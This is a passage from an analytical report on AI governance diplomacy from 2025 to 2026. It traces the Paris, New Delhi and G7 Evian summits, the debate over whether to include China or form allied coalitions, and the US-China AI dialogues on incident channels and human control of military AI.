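Explaining Britain's refusal to sign, a government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the declaration but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street also spoke of balancing opportunity and security. Asked about reports that Washington had questioned the wording, a spokesman replied "This isn’t about the US", according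 to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025). Keir Starmer's spokesman said people should expect Britain to join only initiatives that served its national interest, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025). British officials did not mention China's signature in any of these explanations.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact objected that the refusal to sign would damage Britain's standing (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). In July a minister, Baroness Twycross, wrote to a member of the House of Lords who had raised the matter. She repeated the government's two reasons almost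 word for word and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, but she did not identify a passage that the government had wanted to change (Twycross, 2025).

Some of the people most concerned about safety shared part of the British view. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it considered the text vague and unambitious. But vagueness cannot have been Britain's only reason for not signing, because Britain had written the Bletchley Declaration, which said little about how governance would work in practice, and had asked other countries to sign it.

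The complaint about security is stronger. The Bletchley summit had concentrated on what the most capable models might do in the wrong hands or out of control, while the Paris summit treated safety as one desirable quality among many. CSIS is right about this change in emphasis, but it slightly overstates the change when it writes that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, since the statement uses the words "safe" and "secure". A British government that wanted the summits to deal with dangerous capabilities had a reason not to sign, whatever the United States did. Its public statements do not show whether it would have signed if the United States had.

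### Whether China was still the obstacle

In 2023 most people on both sides of the debate saw China as the difficult party, and Sunak claimed vindication when it signed the summit declaration. China signed again in Paris in 2025, but the country that had done most to build the allied testing arrangements refused to sign.

Washington and Beijing were both more willing to sign texts that suited their existing policies, so China's signature at Paris did not show that it had become the more cooperative power on AI safety. Signing required little of Beijing, because the statement resembled language on inclusive governance that it had already agreed with France. At Seoul, where the ministers' statement dealt with loss of control and misuse, the United States had signed and China had not. Existing policy does not explain every signature, since China had also signed the Bletchley text on frontier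 risk, but it explains more than simply ranking countries by how cooperative they are.

The Paris summit undermines the idea that one could predict which country would be the obstacle from its political system. An election had changed American policy on AI safety within weeks. The United States reportedly objected to the environmental and social content, most of which came from the themes France had chosen. CSIS attributed the difficulty of reaching consensus to the number of participants. The agenda was diluted, as critics had feared, but France's own ambitions explain this well enough without any Chinese pressure.

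France, Japan and the EU signed the summit's statement alongside China, while the United States and Britain did not. This was awkward for Sunak's side of the argument, because if no serious strategy is possible without all the leading AI powers, including China is not enough when the United States stays out. It was at least as awkward for supporters of an allies-first approach, which requires the allies to agree among themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to ensure that democracies control AI and to prepare for its dangers, Free Malaysia Today reported. His criticism assumes that the democracies wanted to do those things together, but in February 2025 the American government was more interested in removing restrictions.

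### DeepSeek as evidence for both sides

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and put its files online for anyone to download. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models then available, and reports of how little it had cost to build soon sent American technology shares down.

Reports about DeepSeek's R1 model called for some caution. At the French hearing, one deputy said it used fifty times less energy than ChatGPT. Benoît Tabaka of Google France, a DeepSeek competitor, replied that little was known about how the model was developed and that a recent study suggested its stated costs were too low. Nocetti added that R1 was not fully open, because DeepSeek had not published all its data. But nobody at the hearing disputed that the model was good.

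Supporters of inclusion saw R1 as evidence that China had to be part of the discussions. Wendy Hall, the Southampton computer scientist who had written about Bletchley, said that "DeepSeek made everybody realize that China is a force to be reckoned with". She did not think countries had to go along with the big companies of the American West Coast, and said "We need global dialogue". Global Times' *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* quoted her remarks from a BBC report. Similarly, the Élysée, Macron's office, held "talks" about bringing DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to the summit, Fortune reported.

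R1 greatly strengthened the second premise of the British argument, that China was a leading developer. It also showed a gap in the allied testing agreement of 2023, because a capable Chinese model was now on computers worldwide and no government in that agreement had arranged with the company to examine it before release.

Others thought R1 proved that the United States had to compete harder, since a small lead would be all the more important to protect. The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative American outlet, referred to DeepSeek's "suspicious development" and read Vance's speech as a promise to block Beijing from subverting American technology. Vance himself promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips.

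Both conclusions rest on the same fact, but Hall's also requires some confidence that talks with Beijing can make AI safer, while Vance's requires confidence that controls and investment can keep China behind. R1 is poor evidence on whether talks can help because it gives no information about how Chinese officials respond to meetings. It is ambiguous evidence on whether China can be kept behind. It showed that a Chinese company could do a great deal with limited hardware, much as Petropoulos had predicted in 2023, but it could not show how much further DeepSeek would have got with unlimited access to American chips.

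The French organisers took a more hopeful lesson from R1. Bouverot told the deputies it showed that open source was a cheaper and more agile route for newcomers such as the French company Mistral. She wanted solutions that respected French values, and noted that DeepSeek could give slanted answers to some political questions. On this reading, R1 was a reason for Europe to build its own models, regardless of its position on talks with China.

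Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier since then. As of December 2026, the best models available for download are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American models by some months. American companies also have more capable models that they have not released. Critics can no longer credibly argue, as they could in 2023, that China is too far behind to matter. But China has not caught up, so defenders of export controls can still argue that the controls help preserve an American lead.

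Because Chinese models trail American ones by months, the timing of any cooperation matters. American developers will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous new capability, and a Chinese model that anyone can download may have it within the year. Supporters of talks would use the interval to warn Beijing and agree on precautions. Supporters of competition would try to lengthen it, which would also give defenders more time to prepare. The two aims conflict less than the rhetoric suggests, although controls intended to slow China down make its officials less likely to trust a warning from Washington.

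### The EU and the American turn

Ursula von der Leyen spoke immediately after Vance, who did not stay to listen. CSIS thought his departure showed how far apart the United States and the EU were on AI policy, but also found it odd, because her message was similar in tone to his. She said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion from the European Commission's InvestAI programme on top of €150 billion in private pledges. In CSIS's account, the speech was about European industry and did not address China's place at the summit.

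EU member states saw the statement in advance, since the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went to national delegations on 7 February. The EU signed it, as did China, but the EU and the United States agreed on more than the list of signatories suggests. CSIS noted that Macron's description of the European model emphasised intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, whereas Brussels had long put fundamental rights and trustworthy AI first. CSIS thought the Trump administration clearly agreed with Macron's move away from rights and risks.

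When Vance offered to work with allies against authoritarian regimes, EU officials were pressing Trump to reverse the Biden administration's restrictions on AI chip exports to some EU countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*. The United States had treated those countries as a possible route for chips to reach China, so their governments had some reason to doubt that it saw them as full partners.

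European commentary was mostly unfriendly to the American position. Agence Europe's *At AI Summit in Paris, J.D. Vance warns EU against excessive regulation* called Vance's speech "highly biased". Before the summit, Chatham House had warned of an unpredictable scramble to develop AI "as the US turns inward and China boasts new capabilities", and Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge saw "a vacuum for global leadership on AI". In Washington, the free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of "risk-averse" European regulation.

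Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister at the time of the Paris summit, later described in Fondation France-Asie's *Interview Nouveaux Regards with Clara Chappaz* a power struggle pitting "a handful of states and companies" that control AI against everyone else. This division puts Washington and Beijing on the same side. In ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), Tom Abram of the Foundation for Strategic Research, a French institute, supported working with Beijing on rules. These are individual views, not EU policy, but they are harder to reconcile with an American-led coalition than the European reservations of 2023 were.

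The Paris summit also made some European officials doubt the value of the series. They told CSIS that, because it had produced so little, they were considering calling for an end to the summits and concentrating on existing work, including the UN's Global Digital Compact and its planned scientific panel. China belongs to the UN, so moving the work there would largely settle the argument over inviting it, but Western hosts could no longer choose which sessions it joined.

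## Global rules or a coalition of allies at New Delhi and Evian in 2026

India hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, a year after the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. In June, G7 leaders met at Evian in France and discussed a forum in which only democracies would work out AI standards. Western politicians had been debating since 2023 whether to seek global rules with China or work only with allies.

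### Two delegations in New Delhi

China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology. India did not keep China out of the plenary session, where Chen spoke on 19 February and presented Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University. Chen held the same rank as China's delegate to Bletchley, well below the vice premier who had gone to Paris. One participant called Chinese attendance "almost nonexistent". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the low attendance to the overlap with Chinese New Year. The holiday could easily explain why companies and researchers were missing.

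Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation, which included Ambassador Sergio Gor and under secretaries from the state and commerce departments (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)).

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) began from Vance's Paris speech and went further. He welcomed the summits' change of focus from "safety" to "action" and "impact", but suspected that it was largely cosmetic, because too many international forums still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". His central line was "We totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that AI rules should serve the needs of particular people and so had to be local, and that central control would slow adoption. He also argued that a focus on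 "speculative risks" protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy, and that controls imposed in the name of safety could become tools of tyranny.

He accepted some regulation. He said the public would trust AI only if governments had frameworks to protect its interests, and that the administration wanted Congress to pass a national framework covering children, censorship, copyright and jobs.

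Local rules are reasonable for many uses of AI. If a hospital or a school uses a model badly, the harm mostly stays in one country, and that country can decide what to do about it. But both sides of the argument over China had accepted since Bletchley that a model built under lax rules in one country can do damage in another, and Kratsios's only answer was to call such risks speculative. In June his government cited national security when it stopped foreigners from using two American models, which suggests that it no longer considered all such risks speculative.

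Kratsios did not mention China by name in the speech or object to its presence. He said American companies could see signs of American innovation in the breakthroughs that "competitor nations" announced. He also promised buyers AI systems with little risk of hidden backdoors and no "embedded political orthodoxies". The United States was competing with China for customers in New Delhi, and the sessions Chinese delegates attended hardly affected that effort.

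### A text that rivals could sign

All seven G7 governments, the EU and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit ended, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its passage on security describes "industry-led voluntary measures" and a better understanding of "potential security aspects" as important. The Bletchley Declaration had at least stressed developers' responsibility for safety. The New Delhi summit also produced a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a network of scientific institutions, but the endorsers only "take note" of them.

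Rivals evidently needed an undemanding text to sign the same statement, but each government also had to like the wording. The Paris statement required almost nothing of its signatories, and Washington still refused to sign it. The New Delhi text differs from it more in tone than in how much it requires. It refers to "respecting national sovereignty", much as Kratsios did, and treats the environment mainly as a question of energy efficiency. It also lacks the language on inclusivity and diversity that had reportedly put the Americans off in Paris.

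The American signature still surprised some observers. The Brookings commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation even while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That is possible, but Kratsios had told the same summit that countries gain nothing from "purely symbolic" international efforts, and the declaration comes close to being one. The administration may have signed just to please a host to which it hoped to sell chips and models, although it did not say so.

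The list of endorsers is poor evidence for either side, because a signature reveals something about a government only if signing requires it to give something up. The list does not show that including China leads to restraint. It also does not confirm the fear that China's presence weakens an agenda, because India had wanted a summit about development and adoption from the start. Brookings described the event, which drew 300,000 people, as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Of the governments represented there, the United States was the most open about disliking tougher language on risk.

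The New Delhi summit did preserve a regular occasion for American and Chinese officials to hear each other talk about AI. Kearns had wanted Britain to invite China in 2023 partly to learn what it was doing, and a summit can provide that modest benefit even if its declaration is weak. The benefit would be larger if the summit discussed dangerous capabilities in some detail.

### The American order and the "trusted partners"

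Three days before the Evian summit opened on 15 June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to bar all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited an unspecified national security concern. To comply, Anthropic had to suspend the models for every customer, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Allied governments and companies lost access overnight.

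Mythos is good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders repair their systems but could also help attackers break into them. The G7 leaders discussed a way round the order for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that these partners would use the models to improve their cyberdefences against rivals like China. Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks and told the Americans that wider access was in their own interest, because nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any time.

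Unnamed sources quoted by The National (2026) argued more bluntly that if "you don't want China to catch up", you should set up trusted partners and exchange innovations with them. This argument is about winning a technological race, and would apply equally if frontier AI posed no danger. The cyberdefence argument is better suited to the debate over safety, because stronger defences offer some protection against harmful uses of AI, including Chinese ones, without needing Beijing's agreement. For example, hospitals and power companies with fewer software flaws are harder to attack, regardless of who built the attacker's model.

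Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, gave the fullest public account of what the leaders wanted. He said governments had to regulate frontier models better to keep them from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes" and of people who might threaten security. But he added that the answer "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies", plainly a reference to the American order. He announced that several democracies would build a platform over the following months to set common standards and share information on cyber threats, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work.

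Sixteen months earlier, Macron had given China a full place at the Paris summit, and he still favoured talking to Beijing. On 11 June, at France's initiative, the G7 and its partner countries held a videoconference with China on trade and economic imbalances, which Macron called the first such meeting in over 20 years. He said at Evian that China would "have a seat at the table" as that work continued. He excluded China only where frontier models were concerned. Britain had similarly separated general discussion from testing at Bletchley, though within one summit rather than across whole forums.

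The leaders decided little. None of their nine joint statements was specifically about frontier AI, though one dealt with children's safety online. The leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to study frontier AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

### What the companies proposed

On 17 June the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of about a dozen AI and software companies. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that they had held a formal session with business representatives during a summit only once before, in 2011.

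Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave the best on-the-record account of the proposal. He told reporters that countries and AI companies were coalescing around a forum in which "different democratic countries", led by the United States, would try to set AI safety standards (Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026)). He added that such standards could help ensure continued access to frontier models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the leaders not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his, and said "the citizens of the free world make the rules". Iain Duncan Smith had used the phrase "free world" in 2023 to explain why China should stay away from Bletchley.

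The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for something broader, an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. It adds that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead the coalition. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Amodei said cooperation should include structured access to frontier models and trade in chips and components, and should exclude China. He also wanted countries to work together against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

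Both articles rely on the same CNBC report, which cites anonymous sources, so they don't corroborate each other. They differ slightly on OpenAI's position, with PYMNTS listing it among the companies that called for the coalition and The Next Web reporting that Altman asked for an international testing forum. The main claim is still believable, because Lehane described something similar in public and Amodei had already argued in Paris that democracies should control AI.

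At his press conference, Trump himself was vaguer and did not say whether he supported the forum. He called AI "the biggest thing ever", said "We have to be very careful with it", and added "we're leading China".

The administration could defend an American-led forum without contradicting Kratsios's rejection of global governance, because he was rejecting universal bodies that might constrain the United States. In a smaller group that it led, Washington would have the most say over the standards and would control the models the other members wanted.

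The companies would have to meet any standards, but they would also gain a market in which Chinese competitors were at a disadvantage. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, still supported the proposal with conditions. Writing for Brookings, he advised the G7 to accept it only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. Without those changes, the forum might only endorse what companies already do.

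### The case for starting with allies

Few supporters of an allies-first approach have set it out in full, and at Evian it came up mostly in fragments. The case for it rests on three claims of unequal strength.

Supporters of a coalition hold that governments with shared values can agree on stricter rules. These governments already exchange intelligence, their courts and newspapers can expose a company that cheats, and they do not suspect one another of using safety talks to steal technology. The record since 2023 gives this some support. The plan for governments to help test new models came from the Bletchley session without China, and the code of conduct came from the G7, to which China does not belong. But the allies have not adopted common laws. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release,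 and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The EU has a binding AI Act, although it has postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes both policies. Even officials who trust each other completely could spend years debating whether the rules should be compulsory.

The approach also relies on a bloc's bargaining power. Its members could offer frontier models, chips and large markets to countries that accept their standards, and withhold them from those that do not. Lehane's remark about access describes this bargain. The bloc's resources are considerable. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures quoted by Tanner and colleagues. Almost all of the bloc's computing power is American,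 however, so the other members would contribute customers, some important suppliers and political support. They would also be bargaining with Washington over their own access while joining it in bargaining with others.

The remaining claim is that China can join later. On this view, the allies lose nothing permanent by starting without Beijing, and they avoid diluting the rules to get its signature. Beijing might eventually accept standards it would not have agreed to write, as countries do when they join trade organisations. This claim had the least support at Evian. Neither Macron in his closing remarks nor Lehane in his description of the forum mentioned conditions for admitting China, and Amodei's reported proposal would deny it chips. Beijing has no reason to join if membership requires it to stay behind.

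It is unclear whether the Evian discussions were a step towards the allies-first approach. Someone who wants allies to agree first so that the eventual global rules are better should want China to join in the end, while someone who wants a coalition to stay ahead of China should want it kept out. Both could sign up to the same forum in 2026, and their difference would matter only once the allies had agreed on something. This ambiguity makes the coalition easier to assemble, but it also gives Beijing less reason to believe the coalition's promises.

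### The replies

The first objection is that a country left out of one forum will build another. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. On the day the Evian summit closed, it invited all countries to join (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July, the same month the UN held its first AI dialogue for all 193 members. China made its proposal long before Evian and after taking full part in the Paris summit, which weakens the claim that exclusion drives Beijing away. The bloc's bargaining power is still limited, because a government that finds the American conditions too demanding can now turn to another forum and download capable Chinese models for free.

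Those models are also the more serious problem for anyone mainly concerned with safety. Standards agreed by democracies would apply to companies in those democracies, and perhaps to foreign companies that want to sell there, but not to a Chinese developer that puts its model online for anyone to copy. Raphaël Bitter of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto called the result "a framework that excludes China altogether" and thought Evian had left its claim to universal legitimacy unanswered (Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). Legitimacy may be the smaller worry, since even a coalition that everyone regarded as legitimate would leave the same models untested.

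Supporters of the coalition have a partial answer, which is that rules for American companies would cover new dangers first as long as American models stay ahead. This is a good reason to set standards without waiting for China, but not to do without China indefinitely. The lead is only months, and the defences that allies could build in that time would help more against cyberattacks than against, say, instructions for making a pathogen.

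The June order damaged the coalition from within. In New Delhi, Kratsios had presented the United States as the only AI superpower "willing and able to truly empower partner nations", and had criticised the Biden administration for putting partners in a second tier. His promise concerned infrastructure that countries would buy and own, while the order concerned models that Anthropic runs for its customers, but the distinction was unlikely to reassure allies. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that Europe and Canada could be "in an extremely vulnerable position". Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", a few days before he reportedly accepted American leadership of the coalition.

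Earlier that month, Canada had said it planned to support middle powers, or like-minded countries, in building their own alternative to the largest AI companies, which are mostly American. The phrase "like-minded countries" had been used in 2023 to exclude China, but here it referred to governments looking for ways to rely less on those companies.

A trusted-partner scheme would relieve the immediate problem but could make allies' dependence more visible. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* pointed out that some allies might get broad access, others limited access, and some none, on conditions of use and oversight acceptable to Washington. Such a scheme can still benefit a country that needs the models to protect its banks. But much of the appeal of the allies-first approach depends on the idea of democracies writing rules together as equals, and the scheme falls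 short of that.

### Where Japan and the EU stand

Japan's position has changed little since 2023, when it launched the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promoted the process at the Evian lunch as a route to "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). She called for action on the serious risks of frontier AI and for better cybersecurity in finance, telecommunications and electricity. She also said Japan was working with like-minded countries and the Global South. The ministry's account does not mention China or an American-led coalition.

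Japan's preferred framework, the Hiroshima process, received mixed support from the G7. In May the digital ministers commended a revised system for companies to report how they follow the Hiroshima code, and welcomed the addition of developing countries to the group that supports it. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts at Evian then left the process out. An American-led forum could draw on the Hiroshima work or replace it, so Tokyo has reason to support allied standards while watching who runs them.

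The European Commission has moved closer to Washington on testing and supply chains. Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that both sides had an interest in Europeans using the best models safely, and praised American steps to make companies release powerful models responsibly. "We test planes before flying them", she said, suggesting that the EU and the United States could lead on AI as they do on aviation safety (Reuters). Aviation safety is a stricter standard than the American scheme for AI, which is voluntary, because regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. About a week later the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths.

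That month the Commission also proposed laws to boost European cloud computing, AI and chips and to reduce reliance on American technology companies. It continued to work in wider forums. In July its representative told the UN meeting that governments needed a credible, independent scientific baseline and should avoid a race to the bottom. The EU wants American models, less dependence on them, and some common understanding with everyone else, and it has not yet had to choose among these aims. Its actions so far do not amount to a decision to keep China out of AI rules.

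The follow-up to Evian continued through the autumn. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, a project that BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) linked to the G7. The digital ministers met online on 20 October and issued a chair's statement on frontier AI, with a high-level group of specialists among the options (春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, describes a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all", a more generous aim than access for trusted partners.

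Takaichi also said at the Evian lunch that Japan hoped to host its own AI summit. If it does, it will have to decide whom to invite, and staying silent about China will be harder.

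## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

The Trump administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi in February. But a month before the G7 leaders discussed a forum of democracies at Evian, Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to hold talks on AI with the Chinese government. He and Xi Jinping met twice more by the end of November, in Washington and then in Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. No host had to decide whether to invite China to these talks, and America's allies had no say in them.

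### How an opponent of global rules came to the table

The Biden administration had already held one round of direct talks with Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state" actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and that this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. China's foreign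 ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Sunak hoped in 2023 that talking to China would make it more careful, whereas Bessent thought China was willing to talk because it was behind. Bill Drexel had suggested something similar about chip controls after Bletchley. The record fits Bessent's explanation only loosely, since China also came to Bletchley and held talks with Biden. China may have been worried about the technology or valued the standing that talks with Washington bring, and Bessent offered no evidence to rule out either motive.

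The administration's change of position was smaller than it looks. Talks between two governments do not create the international bodies that Michael Kratsios objected to in New Delhi, and Washington can discuss misuse by criminals or terrorists without accepting limits on what American companies build. But the administration's view of risk did change. Three months after Kratsios complained of "speculative risks", Bessent treated the misuse of powerful models as a practical problem that called for an arrangement with China.

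It probably helped that American and Chinese officials were already meeting regularly about trade. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States in September. It was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, though an earlier round had taken place in Geneva in 2024. This arrangement gave AI a regular place on the agenda and a senior American sponsor. It also put AI safety next to tariffs and export controls, which could tempt either side to trade one for another.

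Bessent, who never presented the talks as a substitute for competition, said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that in mid-September Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China that weekend.

### What the two governments agreed in September

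Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the passages on AI together, and they are nearly identical.

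| Point | American wording | Chinese wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Direct line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

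According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, so Beijing evidently did not adopt the term in public. The American term can mislead, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, while Trump uses it for AI in general. The dialogue therefore covers existing models.

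Neither text commits anyone to a rule. The phrase "exchange views" requires only a meeting. The incident channel is more concrete, and Bessent had concentrated on it in the pre-summit talks. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

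In *China and the US agree* (2026), carried by ABC News, the Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Some experts it consulted still valued the steps towards regular contact between officials, because those officials might keep a problem from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### Bessent's account of the aims

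Bessent gave the fullest American explanation on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to share "best practices" for assessing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. He also said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

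His most surprising proposal was the exchange on testing, because testing methods can expose a model's weaknesses and the network of safety institutes has not admitted China. Direct talks could give Beijing some of what it cannot get from the network. But "best practices" could mean anything from general advice, like the network's published guidance, to closely held elicitation methods.

Even from a general exchange, each government could learn when the other expects companies to test models, and for which dangers. The federal scheme for access to new American models is voluntary, though, so Washington could describe its companies' usual practice but not guarantee it.

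### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They talked for about an hour about trade, Iran, energy and AI. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described hand-holding, a brief hug and little progress on the disputes over chips.

The next day, Bessent claimed one clear result on AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who approved an operation but let an AI system choose individual targets would meet the second standard but not the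 first. Either version goes further than the 2024 agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

China's published account is weaker. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His appeal is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is general and does not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

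The widely repeated phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least that much but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks on AI or in the wording the two governments published in September. No official text is known to contain it, so it is best read as Trump's description of a conversation.

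Officials held an exchange in September that could be counted as a meeting of the dialogue, and the Chinese commerce ministry called it the first. Both governments then promised another by the end of November. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation there might have been the promised exchange. Reports from Shenzhen do not describe a separate session of officials on AI, and it is unclear whether one took place.

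The incident channel seems to be at an earlier stage. In November Bessent was still speaking of an agreement to establish it. EconoTimes noted that public statements left out who would staff it and what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them another chance to settle these details.

### Rivalry during the talks

On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that he said he would not allow strong rules to suppress the technology. This position can be reconciled with "minimum guardrails", because an understanding between two presidents gives no international body power over American companies. But Trump has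 not yet said which weaker rules he would accept.

Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

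In early 2025, the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices. Udinmwen's article describes Washington as strengthening its ban on Chinese companies while the presidents were agreeing on military AI. These policies are compatible, since a government can distrust a foreign supplier and still want that supplier's government to warn it when something goes wrong. Oliver Dowden took much the same position in 2023, when he defended both the ban on Huawei equipment and China's invitation to Bletchley.

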